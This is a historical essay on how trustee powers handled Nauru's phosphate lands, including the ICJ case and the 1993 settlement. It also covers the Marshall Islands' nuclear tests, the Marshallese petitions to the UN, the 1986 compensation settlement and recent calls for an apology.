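The mandate went to the British Empire. On 2 July 1919 Lloyd George for Britain, William Hughes for Australia and Massey for New Zealand signed an agreement on how to use it. The text appears in Australia's *Nauru Island Agreement Act 1919*. Each government appointed one member of a board, the British Phosphate Commissioners, which took ownership of the phosphate and all the land and equipment used to mine it. The board had to supply the three countries' farms first, and could sell elsewhere only if all three members agreed. It charged the three countries a price based on its costs, which included running the island and repaying the capital. Britain and Australia could each take 42 per cent of the phosphate, and New Zealand 16 per cent.

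The agreement's only reference to the Nauruans is a line on educating the island's children. The only trust it mentions is for surplus money, which the commissioners would hold "in trust for the three Governments".

The League Council confirmed the mandate in December 1920, after these arrangements were in place. Class C mandates had no rule on equal trade, so other League members could not object to the three countries keeping the phosphate for themselves. Australia appointed every administrator of the island, and its partners received the administrators' decisions only for information.

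In 1922 the Permanent Mandates Commission worried that the agreement would put exploiting the phosphate ahead of the interests of the Nauruans. Australia answered that the administrator was independent of the phosphate commissioners. But the agreement barred the three governments from interfering with the mining business, so his independence gave him little power to protect the Nauruans from the effects of mining. The Commission kept asking about Nauru but never got the agreement changed.

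### What the phosphate was worth

In English law a trustee normally may not buy the trust's property, even at a price that seems fair, because nobody can bargain properly on both sides of a sale. The three governments bought phosphate from the island they held in trust for almost fifty years. It was roughly true, as their defenders said, that the phosphate commissioners made no profit, but the governments didn't need one because they benefited from cheap fertiliser.

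Helen Hughes tried to work out how much this was worth. The table uses her figures for two years, in Australian pounds. The implied transfer is the gap between the price charged for Nauru's phosphate and the price of phosphate from elsewhere, multiplied by the tons shipped.

| | Year to June 1950 | Year to June 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Tons shipped | 1,009,266 | 1,338,681 |
| Price charged per ton | £A1.58 | £A2.20 |
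| American export price per ton | £A3.64 | £A4.03 |
| French Polynesian export price per ton | £A4.07 | £A6.05 |
| Royalties to Nauruans | £A44,045 | £A249,776 |
| Royalties per ton | £A0.04 | £A0.19 |
| Island administration, paid from phosphate | £A37,443 | £A470,667 |
| Implied transfer | £A2.1–2.5 million | £A2.5–5.2 million |

For 1961, the American price gives a gap of £A1.83 a ton and a transfer of about £A2.45 million. There were 2,409 Nauruans that year, so the transfer came to just over £A1,000 per person, about three times a Nauruan man's annual basic wage. Her annual figures for 1949 to 1961 add up to a transfer of between £A30 million and £A55 million. Nauruans received about £A1.35 million in royalties over the same period.

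These estimates come from someone who was working for one side. Her data came from official reports, but the commissioners refused to show their costs to the United Nations or the Nauruans, and their stated prices seem to be averages across three islands. American phosphate was lower grade than Nauru's, so the lower estimate is cautious. Phosphate from the French Polynesian mine was closer in quality, but the mine was smaller, and Nauru might not have found buyers for another million tons at that price. The phosphate commissioners held a stake in that mine and presumably profited from its higher prices.

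The commissioners also deserve some credit for paying for the island's government, although Helen Hughes thought that about half of this money was spent on people other than Nauruans, such as the mine's Chinese and Pacific Island workers. Even if all of it counts as a benefit to Nauruans, the total for 1961 was about £A720,000, less than a third of the lower estimate of the transfer. Some of the gain probably never reached the farmers. Hughes noted that fertiliser manufacturers in New South Wales had recently raised their prices by more than the increase in the cost of phosphate.

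The best evidence that the commissioners could have paid more comes from Ocean Island, a British colony nearby where they also mined. By 1964 they were paying 25 shillings and 8 pence a ton there in royalties and contributions to the colony's government, compared with 14 shillings and 8 pence on Nauru. In talks that year the Nauruans asked for the Ocean Island rate, which would have raised their royalty from 3 shillings and 8 pence to 14 shillings and 8 pence. Australia offered 7 shillings, and the only reason it gave for the lower rate was that the British colony needed the money more.

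Australia said that it was mediating in these talks between the Nauruans and the commissioners, but it had an interest in the outcome because it part-owned the mine, governed the island and took most of the phosphate. The commissioners had refused to let the Nauruans bring an economic adviser to an earlier meeting. They also maintained that the Nauruans had no legal right to royalties and received them only out of goodwill.

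### Where the Nauruans would live

Mining removed the soil and left a plateau of coral pinnacles, some as tall as a house, where people could neither build nor farm. By 1964 the commissioners had mined 1,280 of the island's 5,263 acres and planned to mine about 2,250 more.

The visiting missions found Nauru prosperous. In 1965 Nauruans paid no taxes and had free schools and medical care, and the island had over a thousand motor vehicles. The 1962 mission, led by the British diplomat Sir Hugh Foot, called Nauru "a false paradise" because everyone knew that the phosphate would run out within a few decades. It thought the Nauruans had to find another home. It also noted that Nauruan leaders had no part in running the mine and so lacked experience of the decisions they would soon face.

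In 1960 the three governments offered to take the Nauruans in as citizens of whichever country they chose. The elected Nauru Local Government Council told Australia that the offer was generous but "far short of our requirements", because it would have scattered them. According to the council, Australian officials spent the next few years quoting the word "generous" at the United Nations without the objection that followed it. In 1961 a Bolivian delegate called the Nauruans "masters of indecision".

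Australia then proposed resettling the Nauruans on Curtis Island, off the coast of Queensland. It would buy the island and give them the freehold, and the three governments would pay for housing, water, electricity and new businesses, at a cost of about £A10 million. The Nauruans would become Australian citizens with their own local council. They wanted to be a separate nation on the island, but were willing to leave defence and quarantine to Australia. Australia would not give up land it regarded as part of Queensland, and in August 1964 the Nauruans decided to stay on Nauru.

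Australia's refusal was understandable and its offer was serious, but £A10 million was only two to four years' worth of the implied transfer at the 1961 rate. The UN Charter also required the trustees to lead the Nauruans towards self-government or independence, but they were offering something like a town council in another country. The 1965 mission hoped for a compromise between the two positions and did not want either side to give up on resettlement.

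The Nauruans now asked for their mined land to be made usable again. Foot's mission had thought this prohibitively expensive. The 1965 mission said its members were not experts and made no recommendation on this, though it supported better royalties and an elected legislature. The phosphate commissioners put the cost at £A128 million, most of it for levelling the pinnacles and shipping in 22.5 million tons of soil.

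That was a huge sum for an island of fewer than 5,000 people. But the commissioners calculated that if they raised output as planned, it would add only about £A2 to the price of each remaining ton. Nauru's phosphate cost about £A2.50 a ton in 1963, so the full price would have been about £A4.50. This was a little more than American phosphate had cost two years earlier and much less than phosphate from French Polynesia. Restoring the land looks unaffordable mainly if one assumes that the three countries were entitled to keep buying phosphate at about half the market price.

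The UN General Assembly sided with the Nauruans. In December 1966 it recommended that the three governments start restoring the island "irrespective of the cost involved". But the following year the Trusteeship Council failed to adopt a Liberian draft that would have made the three governments pay, and said only that it hoped both sides would find a solution.

### Buying the mine

Hammer DeRoburt, the Nauruans' head chief, wanted both independence and the phosphate mine, and got them within four years of rejecting resettlement on Curtis Island. Under an agreement of 14 November 1967, the Nauruans bought the mining plant on Nauru for about A$21 million and would receive the net proceeds of all phosphate mined from 1 July 1967. Nauru became independent on 31 January 1968 and finished paying for the plant in 1970.

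The old phosphate price had included charges to repay the capital, and sales had also financed every later extension of the works. The Nauruans were therefore buying equipment that phosphate from their island had already largely paid for.

The three governments agreed to pay the Nauruans about A$11 a ton for their phosphate, roughly twice what the commissioners had charged in 1963. This is £A5.50 in the old currency, which falls between the American and French Polynesian prices that Helen Hughes had used and suggests that her estimates were reasonable.

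The agreement did not mention the land already mined. In 1966 the Nauruans had cited an estimate of A$91 million for restoring it and proposed that the three governments share the cost according to how much each had benefited. The governments replied that the new financial terms were generous enough to cover restoration. DeRoburt told the Trusteeship Council in November 1967 that his people accepted responsibility for land mined after 1 July, when they began to receive the proceeds, but would keep seeking a settlement for land mined earlier.

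### Nauru goes to court

For fifteen years Nauru did little more than make requests to Australia. An Australian minister rejected the first in February 1969. Nauru's president raised the matter twice with Australian ministers in the 1970s and wrote formally in 1983, again without success.

In December 1986 Nauru set up a commission of inquiry under Christopher Weeramantry, a Sri Lankan judge and law professor. It also asked the three governments not to spend the phosphate commissioners' remaining funds until the inquiry had finished. The three governments divided the money among themselves and ended the 1919 agreement on 9 February 1987. The commission reported in 1988 that they were responsible for restoring the land mined before independence.

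Nauru brought a case against Australia at the International Court of Justice on 19 May 1989. It was now a state suing over its own land, so it avoided the standing problem that had defeated Ethiopia and Liberia in 1966. It argued that Australia had broken the Charter and the trusteeship agreement, denied the Nauruans control of their natural resources, and abused its powers as administrator. M. Rafiqul Islam, an academic lawyer who wrote about the dispute while it was before the Court, called it a test case for economic self-determination in the full title of *The Dispute Between Nauru and Australia over Rehabilitation* (2012).

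Australia argued that the International Court of Justice should not hear the case. The Court addressed Australia's objections in turn in *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru (Nauru v. Australia)* (1992).

Australia first objected that its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction excluded disputes that the parties had agreed to settle in some other way, and that disputes under the trusteeship belonged to the United Nations. The judges unanimously rejected this objection because the exclusion applied only to agreements between states, and Nauru and Australia had made none on this subject since Nauru's independence.

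Australia next objected that the Nauruans had waived their claim in 1967. It argued that the purchase agreement was supposed to be comprehensive, and that DeRoburt had told a UN committee that December that phosphate revenue would make it possible to solve the problem of the mined land. The negotiation records seriously weakened this argument. The three governments had proposed a clause under which the money covered restoration, and according to the minutes for May 1967, the Nauruans would maintain their claim whatever the financial terms. The Court found no clear waiver and rejected the objection by 12 votes to 1.

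A harder question was whether Australia could still be held responsible after the trusteeship ended. Australia argued that only the United Nations could judge how a trustee had behaved, and that the General Assembly had released the three governments from responsibility when it ended the trusteeship without reservations. The Court conceded that this might be a good objection in some cases, but rejected it here, also by 12 votes to 1. The delegates who voted in 1967 had known that the dispute over the land was still open, so their resolution could not have settled it. The ruling helped Nauru but did not establish that former trustees in general remain liable, and a people whose leaders had not raised their claim at independence might well have lost.

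Australia also objected that Nauru had waited too long and that documents might have disappeared in the meantime. The judges replied that international law sets no fixed time limit and that Nauru had kept raising the matter, if only in conversation. They promised that the delay would not disadvantage Australia later. Australia further complained that Nauru had acted inconsistently and in bad faith. The judges rejected each objection by 12 votes to 1.

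The closest vote, 9 to 4, rejected Australia's objection that Britain and New Zealand were not parties to the case. The Court can judge a state only with its consent. In 1954 it had refused to decide whether Italy could have gold that belonged to Albania, because it would first have had to decide whether Albania, which was not a party, had wronged Italy. Australia argued that the three governments had been joint trustees of Nauru, so a ruling against one would be a ruling against all. The majority answered that it could decide what Australia owed without first ruling on the other two.

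The four dissenters, including the Court's president, Sir Robert Jennings, were reasonably concerned that finding Australia in breach of the trusteeship agreement would also implicate its partners, since Australia had governed Nauru on behalf of all three trustees. But if the dissenters had won, a group of trustees could have protected itself from any lawsuit as long as one member did not accept the Court's jurisdiction. The majority left open whether Australia would have to pay for all of the damage or only a share.

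The Court unanimously sided with Australia on one point. Nauru had asked for a part of the phosphate commissioners' overseas funds, and Australia admitted that some of this money might have come from selling Nauru's phosphate. But Nauru had left the funds out of its 1989 application and added them in a later document, so the Court treated this as a new claim and refused to hear it. Even if the Court had heard the claim, Nauru would still have had to show how much of the money came from its own island.

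DeRoburt had appeared for Nauru at the hearings in 1991. He died less than three weeks after the judgment.

### The 1993 settlement

In 1992 the Court decided only that the case could go ahead. The Government of Australia (1993) filed its written defence on 29 March 1993, but the Court never held hearings on whether Australia had done anything wrong. On 10 August the two governments signed a settlement. The agreement and a joint declaration on future cooperation appeared later that year as *Australia-Republic of Nauru* (1993).

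Australia agreed to pay A$107 million without accepting responsibility for the land. It paid about A$57 million within a year or so and was to pay the other A$50 million over twenty years, at A$2.5 million a year adjusted for inflation. Britain and New Zealand each gave Australia A$12 million towards the cost. In return, Nauru dropped the case and gave up any further claims against the three governments over the phosphate and their administration of the island.

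The settlement was large for a country of about 10,000 people, and more than any other mandated or trust territory had obtained from its former trustees through a court case. It was small compared with the claim, because Australian prices had risen more than sixfold since 1966 and that year's restoration estimate of A$91 million would have been about A$600 million in 1993. The settlement also would not have repaid the implied transfer, since the estimates for 1949 to 1961 alone come to between A$60 million and A$110 million before interest or inflation.

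Both sides had reasons to settle. Australia avoided the risk of a public judgment that it had broken a sacred trust, and Nauru, whose phosphate was running out, got money quickly. But the settlement left the most important legal questions unanswered: whether a trustee must repair land it has mined, and whether it may sell a territory's resources to itself at cost.

### Nauru's own record

After independence, Nauru mined the rest of its plateau as quickly as its trustees had. About a third of the phosphate had been mined by the mid-1960s, so most of the mining took place under Nauruan governments, and DeRoburt had accepted responsibility for restoring the land they mined. When phosphate prices soared in the 1970s, Nauruans were among the richest people in the world, and their governments could have paid for large-scale restoration but did not.

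The Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust, which was meant to support the islanders after the mining ended, held more than A$1 billion at its peak around 1990. The British newspaper The Independent described several of Nauru's troubled investments, including a national airline with repeated problems, a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that used up about £2 million and flopped, and Nauru House, a Melbourne office tower that needed repairs costing millions. Governments also borrowed heavily against the trust's property, and dishonest advisers took a share. In 2004 creditors seized Nauru House and other buildings. Very little was left for the landowners and pensioners who had relied on the trust.

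Nauruan politicians made these decisions, and the trustees are not to blame for them. The trustees did leave Nauru with a single industry and with leaders they had kept away from its accounts, as Foot's mission had warned in 1962. That explains some early mistakes, but it's a poor excuse for losing a fortune more than twenty years later. It would be fair to hold the three governments responsible for the land mined before July 1967 and for the underpayment, and Nauru's governments responsible for the later mining and the lost savings. This is close to the division DeRoburt proposed in 1967.

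Nauruans cannot grow much food on the mined land and depend on imported processed food. The Independent reported that they had among the world's highest rates of diabetes and heart disease.

Since 2001 Nauru has earned much of its income by holding asylum seekers for Australia. In 2025 Australia agreed to pay it A$408 million upfront and about A$70 million a year to take in people whom Australia wanted to deport but could not send home. The upfront payment was almost four times the 1993 settlement. Nauru also set up a new savings fund in 2015 with contributions from Australia and Taiwan. The donors help oversee it, and Nauru cannot draw on it before 2033.

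The Nauru Rehabilitation Corporation, a state company founded in 1999, began work on the land only in 2008, with Australian help. It breaks up the pinnacles and crushes the rock, some of which builders can use. By 2026 it had levelled only small areas, and most of the plateau was still bare coral or scrub. The government wants to move most of the population there from the coast, where rising seas threaten their homes. In 2025 it began selling citizenship to foreigners, for about US$105,000 each, to help pay for the work. The first site covers about ten of the more than a thousand hectares that the mining damaged.

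## The Marshall Islands: nuclear tests in a strategic trust territory

In the Marshall Islands, north of Nauru, the United States also ruined land it was supposed to look after as trustee. It exploded 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958, all but two of them while it governed the islands in trust for their people. In 1954, before most of the tests had taken place, the Marshallese asked the United Nations to stop them. The Trusteeship Council recommended precautions instead.

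### A trust that allowed bases

American forces captured the islands from Japan in 1944. The army and navy wanted to annex them after the war, for much the same reason Australia had wanted New Guinea in 1919, but the United States had promised not to seek territory. A strategic trusteeship allowed it to have bases there without annexing the islands.

The American government drafted the trusteeship agreement, and the Security Council approved it as resolution 21, the *Resolution of 2 April 1947* (UN Security Council, 1947). The agreement made the whole territory a strategic area, and Article 5 entitled the United States to build bases, put up fortifications and station troops there. The League had forbidden Japan to do this in the same islands. The Council invited India and New Zealand to join its discussion without a vote, but it did not invite any islanders.

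Article 13 of the trusteeship agreement applied the Charter's rules on reports, petitions and visiting missions, but let the United States decide how far they applied in any area it closed for security reasons. In December 1947 the United States closed Enewetak, an atoll it was preparing for nuclear tests, so UN supervision was weakest where the tests happened.

Under Article 15, nobody could alter or end the trusteeship agreement without American consent. The Soviet Union wanted the Security Council to have the power to do so, and the United States refused. Other trustees also had to consent to changes in their agreements, but the United States could also veto changes in the Security Council.

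Article 6 of the agreement also required the United States to "protect the inhabitants against the loss of their lands and resources", to protect their health, and to promote their development towards self-government or independence. No article covers nuclear weapons, although the United States had exploded two in the islands the summer before, with foreign observers watching.

### Bikini before the trusteeship

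In January 1946 the United States chose Bikini, an atoll in the northern Marshalls, for the first peacetime nuclear tests. American officials told the roughly 167 people who lived there that they would be leaving temporarily, "for the good of all mankind". Paula Gaviria Betancur, the UN's special rapporteur on internally displaced people, visited the islands in 2024 and recounts in *Visit to the Marshall Islands* (2025) that officials pressed the Bikinians to consent and misled them about how long they would be away. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, wrote to President Truman that scientists could learn more by laboratory methods, but the tests went ahead in July.

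The two explosions of July 1946 took place before the trusteeship, when the United States was a military occupier and had no agreement with anyone about governing the islands. It conducted the other 65 tests after April 1947, by which time it had accepted a duty to protect the inhabitants. People often count all 67 as tests under the trusteeship, as the United Nations did in a summary of a Marshallese speech in 2025.

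By then the Bikinians were already short of food on Rongerik, an atoll with less than a square mile of farmable land. An American investigation found them starving, and in 1948 the United States moved them to Kwajalein and then to Kili. Kili had no lagoon to fish in and no reef to protect it from the sea. The Bikinians had voted to go there. Gaviria Betancur doubts the choice was free, because they could not stay on Kwajalein and Kili was one of the few islands that no paramount chief controlled.

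The table follows Gaviria Betancur's account of the communities that the tests displaced. The Enewetak and Enjebi peoples lived on different parts of the same atoll.

| Community | First moved for the tests | Attempt to return | Situation in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bikini | 1946 | Some returned in 1971 and left again in 1978 | Mostly on Kili and Ejit |
| Enewetak | 1946, for that summer's tests; again in 1947, to Ujelang | 1980, to three cleaned islands | Back on part of their land |
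| Enjebi | 1946, for that summer's tests; again in 1947, to Ujelang | 1980, but only to the Enewetak people's islands | Still displaced from their own land |
| Rongelap | 1946, for that summer's tests; again in 1954, after fallout | 1957; left again in 1985 | Still displaced |
| Utirik | 1954, after fallout | After about three months | Living on Utirik |

The United States carried out 44 of the tests at or near Enewetak and 23 at Bikini. In its first report on the subject, *Addressing the challenges and barriers* (2024), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) puts their combined yield at about 7,200 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

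### Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini under the code name Castle Bravo. It yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected, and the wind carried the fallout over inhabited atolls to the east.

In 1946 the United States moved the people of Rongelap to another atoll as a precaution before it tested two bombs of about 23 kilotons each. Bravo was more than six hundred times as powerful as either, but the United States did not move them or tell them about the tests. Children played in the white ash that fell on the island. Within a day, the 82 people on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae began to suffer from radiation sickness.

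The United States learned of the exposure soon after the explosion but took more than 48 hours to evacuate the people of Rongelap. It took 72 hours to evacuate the 157 people on Utirik, by which time it had already evacuated 28 American servicemen from a weather station on Rongerik. It never evacuated Ailuk. Officials knew that the people there would receive more radiation than the permitted limit, but thought the effort of moving them "too great" for the health risk, according to records that OHCHR quotes.

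American doctors then began Project 4.1, a study of the fallout's effects on the people exposed to it. The Marshallese government says the doctors experimented on its people without consent. An American government committee concluded in 1995 that nobody had deliberately exposed the islanders to study them. But it found that doctors had mixed research with treatment over the years, and that some of this research could not have helped the patients.

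The record on Rongelap's resettlement is more damaging. In 1957 the United States declared the atoll "perfectly safe for human habitation" and let its people go home, although it knew that radioactivity remained. An official report stated that their return would provide "most valuable ecological radiation data on human beings". The Rongelapese had been asking to go home, so this does not prove that the United States sent them back for research, but the officials who judged the island's safety also had a use for the data.

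Over the next three decades the Rongelapese suffered more miscarriages, stillbirths and thyroid disease. In 1983 the Marshallese parliament, the Nitijela, formally asked the United States to move them. The United States refused, and Gaviria Betancur writes that the United Nations also declined to help. In 1985 Greenpeace took the remaining 300 or so people to the island of Mejatto.

The return to Bikini failed in much the same way. The United States spent less than a year cleaning the atoll and then declared it fit to live on. Many Bikinians did not believe this. Those who went back absorbed caesium-137, a radioactive metal, and in 1978 the United States moved them off again.

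The United States cleaned up part of Enewetak in the late 1970s, putting radioactive waste in a bomb crater on Runit Island and covering it with a concrete dome. The crater has no lining, and groundwater inside it rises and falls with the tide. The US Department of Energy says a leak would make little difference because the lagoon already contains far more radioactivity than the dome. This may be correct, but it is unlikely to reassure people who eat fish from the lagoon.

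The United States also used the strategic area for a military base and a missile range. In 1951 it moved more than 500 Marshallese off Kwajalein Island, where it had the base, to the much smaller island of Ebeye. The landowners received nothing until 1964, when they signed a 99-year lease under threat of compulsory purchase. The military then turned the atoll into a range, which it still uses, for missiles fired from the American mainland, and moved more islanders to Ebeye to make room. Some landowners occupied their islands in protest, and in 1986 the Marshallese government itself took the land compulsorily and removed the protesters.

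### The petition of 1954

Seven weeks after Bravo, the Marshallese Congress Hold-Over Committee, which acted for the islands' congress between sessions, petitioned the United Nations. The committee asked "Where next?" and listed the land that foreigners had already taken. Japan had fortified the best parts of six atolls, and their owners had got back only one island. The Americans had since taken Bikini and Enewetak for atomic tests and were keeping Kwajalein for the military.

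The petitioners first asked that all the tests stop immediately. If the tests were "absolutely necessary" for the well-being of all the people of the world and could not be held elsewhere, they wanted the Americans to move people and their valuables to safety before each test, set money aside for lost land and houses, train Marshallese health workers, and teach islanders how to protect themselves. Nobody had told the people of Rongelap not to drink the water after the ash fell.

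Asking for precautions was sensible, since the petitioners had no power to stop the tests. But this second request allowed the United States to satisfy part of the petition while it continued testing.

The petition reached the United Nations on 6 May 1954, and the United States tested another bomb the following week. Four American departments and agencies agreed on a public reply, in which the government "greatly regrets" the effects that the tests "appear to have had" on certain inhabitants (State Department's *Marshallese Petition*). In July the American representative told the Trusteeship Council, prematurely at best, that everyone exposed to radiation was healthy again. The representative also said that some of the experiments would have been at least as dangerous anywhere else under American jurisdiction.

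Dwight Heine spoke for the petitioners in New York. A private American report praised him for representing the United States and the "free world" as well as the islanders. The remark suggests how little hostility the United States faced from the islanders themselves.

The Council considered three draft resolutions. Gerig's *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests* sets out the votes for a colleague at the State Department. All three drafts failed in the petitions committee, where a joint draft by Belgium, Britain and France tied 3 to 3. In the full Council, the joint draft passed by 9 votes to 3, with India, Syria and the Soviet Union against. The Soviet draft won only the Soviet vote. The United States voted on a complaint about its own conduct, though the joint draft would have passed without its vote.

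India wanted to ask the International Court of Justice whether a trustee could lawfully test nuclear weapons in a trust territory. China and the six administering states on the Council voted this down. India said it would take the idea to the General Assembly, where American delegates had instructions to support any text like the one the Council had adopted. The Assembly never put the question to the Court.

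The legality of the tests was arguable on both sides. Critics said that the UN Charter let a trustee set land aside for security but not test weapons there, and that the United States had promised to protect the islanders' health. The Americans could answer that international peace was the first aim of trusteeship under Article 76 of the Charter, and that their weapons helped to keep it. The critics seem to have had the better argument about Bikini and Enewetak, because people can live near a base, but the tests took away land that Article 6 of the trusteeship agreement required the United States to protect.

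### The petition of 1956

In March 1956 a visiting mission under Sir John McPherson came to Majuro, the territory's headquarters in the Marshalls. Members of the Hold-Over Committee told it that officials had just announced more tests, and repeated their requests of 1954. The mission was unsure whether they meant these requests for the Trusteeship Council, so it called one of them back to ask. The committee then put its position in writing. That April the secretary of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, circulated a file containing the petition and the American reply (McCool (1956), in *Petitions of the Marshallese and Related Actions*).

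The twelve signatories acknowledged that the Rongelapese had good houses and excellent medical care in their temporary home. But the United States had ignored the request to stop testing, and nobody had paid for Bikini or Enewetak in the ten years since the first removal. They wrote that land was "the very life of the people". They added that they were not rejecting American government, and called the United States "the most agreeable" administering authority they had ever had.

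American officials used the petitioners' own words to argue against the first request in their draft reply. They wrote that the tests were "absolutely necessary for the eventual well-being of all the people of this world" because the Soviet Union threatened the free world and no disarmament agreement existed. President Eisenhower had made the decision himself. The petitioners had not said who should judge whether the tests were necessary, and the United States made that judgment alone.

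The reply gave much more detail on precautions. The danger zone would include no inhabited island. Planes would track the radioactive clouds, and teams with radiation monitors and radios would be stationed on sixteen islands. These precautions were a real improvement on the arrangements for Bravo, though they were not the petitioners' first request. The officials also conceded that the Marshallese had "cause for dissatisfaction" about their land claims.

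V. K. Krishna Menon of India urged the Council to oppose the tests, arguing that a trust territory belonged to no particular country and was the responsibility of the United Nations. He also called for an end to Soviet tests. On 29 March he lost by 9 votes to 4. The United States then carried out 49 more tests in the islands, by OHCHR's count, so almost three quarters of all the tests there came after the Council first considered the matter.

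The Council had also asked the United States to settle the land claims urgently. That November the Bikinians received $25,000 in cash and a $300,000 trust fund for the use of their atoll. The request may have sped up the settlement, although American officials had already agreed in principle to pay.

### Did the United Nations authorise the tests?

The Marshall Islands National Nuclear Commission, a government body, said in 2021 that these two resolutions were the only times the United Nations had "authorized the detonation of nuclear weapons". Newspapers had reported the first resolution in similar terms. Australian Associated Press's *United Nations Approve U.S. Atom Experiments in Marshall Islands* said the Council had recommended that the United States continue its experiments.

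In resolution 1082, *Petition from the Marshallese people* (1954), adopted on 15 July 1954, the Council made a conditional recommendation that stopped short of approving the tests. If the administering authority considered further tests necessary for world peace and security, it should take precautions, including those the petitioners had requested, to ensure that no inhabitants "are again endangered". In resolution 1493, from 1956, the Council noted that the United States had decided to test, reaffirmed the earlier resolution, and recommended precautions and compensation. A British minister described the second resolution to Parliament in the same terms and did not mention approval (Hansard (1956)).

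"Authorised" is therefore too strong a legal term for what the Trusteeship Council did. The United States did not ask for permission, and the Trusteeship Council could only make recommendations. The Security Council had also reserved security questions in the strategic area for itself. If testing was unlawful under the 1947 agreement, resolutions 1082 and 1493 did not make it lawful.

But the Marshallese are right about the Council's political role. They asked the Council to stop the tests, but it left the decision to the state conducting them and refused to ask a court whether the tests were legal. After the 1956 vote, an American news agency reported that the United Nations had given the tests "its blessing", and the United States had no reason to correct this. The Marshall Islands government's more recent wording, that tests continued "under the auspices" of the two resolutions (Marshall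 Islands, 2026), is easier to defend.

The Marshallese can also cite the resolutions against the United States. When the Council adopted resolution 1082, it relied on an American assurance of "no permanent displacement of inhabitants from their homes". The Bikinians had already been away for eight years and still are. Three years after the Council recommended that nobody be endangered again, the United States let the Rongelapese return to a contaminated atoll.

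People from the islands kept appealing to the Council. In 1979 the Marshall Islands Nitijela sent it a resolution holding the United States liable to the Bikinians under the trusteeship agreement (Marshall Islands Nitijela, 1980). That year a former American volunteer on Utirik also spoke to it about fallout. In 1981 the Bikinians' lawyer, Jonathan Weisgall, appeared with their magistrate and a Harvard professor of medicine (Weisgall, 1981, *Statement of Jonathan M. Weisgall*). The Council had no power to award them anything.

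### The settlement of 1986

The Marshall Islands adopted a constitution in 1979 and became a state in free association with the United States on 21 October 1986, under the Compact of Free Association. The United States considered its trusteeship over from that day, though the Security Council did not agree to end it until December 1990. In section 177 of the Compact, the United States accepted responsibility for compensating Marshallese citizens for loss or damage from the nuclear tests.

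Under a separate agreement, the United States paid $150 million into a fund, and in return the Marshall Islands accepted "the full settlement of all claims, past, present and future". Its citizens could no longer sue the United States over the tests. American courts have dismissed their lawsuits ever since, including one by the Bikinians in 2009.

The fund was supposed to earn $18 million a year for fifteen years. Most of this was for the people of Bikini, Enewetak, Rongelap and Utirik, with smaller sums for health care and radiation surveys. The agreement allotted $45.75 million for awards by a Nuclear Claims Tribunal, which the Marshall Islands set up in 1987.

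The Tribunal awarded more than $2.3 billion for injuries and damage to land, about fifty times that allotment. It paid claimants part of their awards until the money ran out, and nobody has received full compensation. Owners of land on Bikini and Enewetak received less than 1 per cent of their awards. OHCHR notes that the Tribunal never made awards on the claims from other atolls.

The United States says it has provided about $850 million to the affected communities, including payments from before 1986. The sum is large for a small population, but it would cover little more than a third of the Tribunal's awards even if all of it counted towards them.

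The Tribunal's figures are open to challenge. The United States did not contest the claims before it, and much of the total depends on how clean the land has to be. The Tribunal used an American domestic standard of 15 millirem of extra radiation a year, while the Department of Energy uses an international limit of 100 millirem and finds that doses on the islands are below it. Cleaning up to the international limit would cost much less. But it is hard to explain to the Marshallese why they should live with more radiation from American bombs than the American government would have accepted at home.

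The 1986 agreement allowed the Marshall Islands to ask the US Congress for more money if the country discovered losses that nobody could reasonably have identified at the time, and if these made the settlement "manifestly inadequate". The country filed such a petition in September 2000, citing newly declassified records and advances in science. A working group convened by the State Department concluded in 2004 that the petition did not meet the conditions. Congress has never acted on the petition, and the agreement does not oblige it to.

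The United States maintains that the settlement was full and final, and a state that pays to settle a dispute can fairly expect it not to be reopened. Marshallese voters had approved the Compact in 1983, their leaders had lawyers, and the agreement also brought self-government, economic aid and the right to live and work in the United States.

In ordinary trust law, though, a beneficiary's agreement to release a trustee has little legal effect unless the beneficiary knew the relevant facts. The United States negotiated this release with people it still governed, and it had many of the records on who had received how much fallout, some of which were still secret when the Marshallese signed. In 2026 OHCHR was still asking the United States to declassify radiation data and test records.

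Oxford Human Rights Hub's *United States Must Formally Apologize to the Republic of Marshall Islands* argues instead from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which guarantees an "effective remedy" for violations. This seems a weaker basis for challenging the original bargain, because the United States ratified the covenant only in 1992. It may be a stronger basis for challenging Congress's inaction since.

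The Nauruans had preserved their claim against Australia by refusing to sign a release at independence. Even if the Marshall Islands had not signed a release, it could not have sued the United States in the same way, because the United States had withdrawn its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction earlier in 1986.

New agreements under the Compact took effect in May 2024. They provide more economic aid until 2043, including $5 million for a museum and research facility and $10 million to make documents about the tests easier to use. They do not change the 1986 settlement.

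### Asking the Trusteeship Council for an apology

With American courts closed to them and Congress silent, the Marshallese have turned back to the United Nations. In a 2024 report, OHCHR urged the United States to consider a formal apology and full reparation, according to BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands*. In a September 2025 speech to the General Assembly, the Marshall Islands asked for an apology from the United Nations itself for the tests, which had taken place "under its flag", and for ignoring Marshallese requests to stop them. It also noted that the Trusteeship Council was due to meet in December.

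The Council has had no territories to supervise since Palau left the system in 1994, and its only members are now China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It met on 12 December 2025 to elect its officers. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Consejo de Administración Fiduciaria* (2025), a transcript of the meeting, records that a French diplomat became president and James Kariuki of Britain vice-president. Kariuki, who was chairing, then said that a letter with a request from the Marshall Islands had arrived the previous afternoon. He proposed that the presidency consult the Marshallese delegation. Nobody else wished to speak, and he adjourned the meeting without setting a date for the next one.

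France and Britain, which were to hold these consultations, had drafted resolution 1082 with Belgium. They do not need American consent to revisit it, because no member has a veto in the Trusteeship Council.

President Hilda Heine again asked the General Assembly for an apology in September 2026, calling it "long overdue" (PINA's *President Heine warns against seabed mining, calls for UN nuclear testing apology* (2026)). On 1 October the UN Human Rights Council (2026) debated a second OHCHR report (A/HRC/63/76). OHCHR recommended that the international community consider steps, through the Trusteeship Council, to acknowledge and apologise for the tests' effects on human rights. It also found that the 1986 settlement had left out harm to future generations, moral damage and environmental degradation. Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests*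 (2026) reports that the United States, which had left the Human Rights Council the year before, took no part in the debate.

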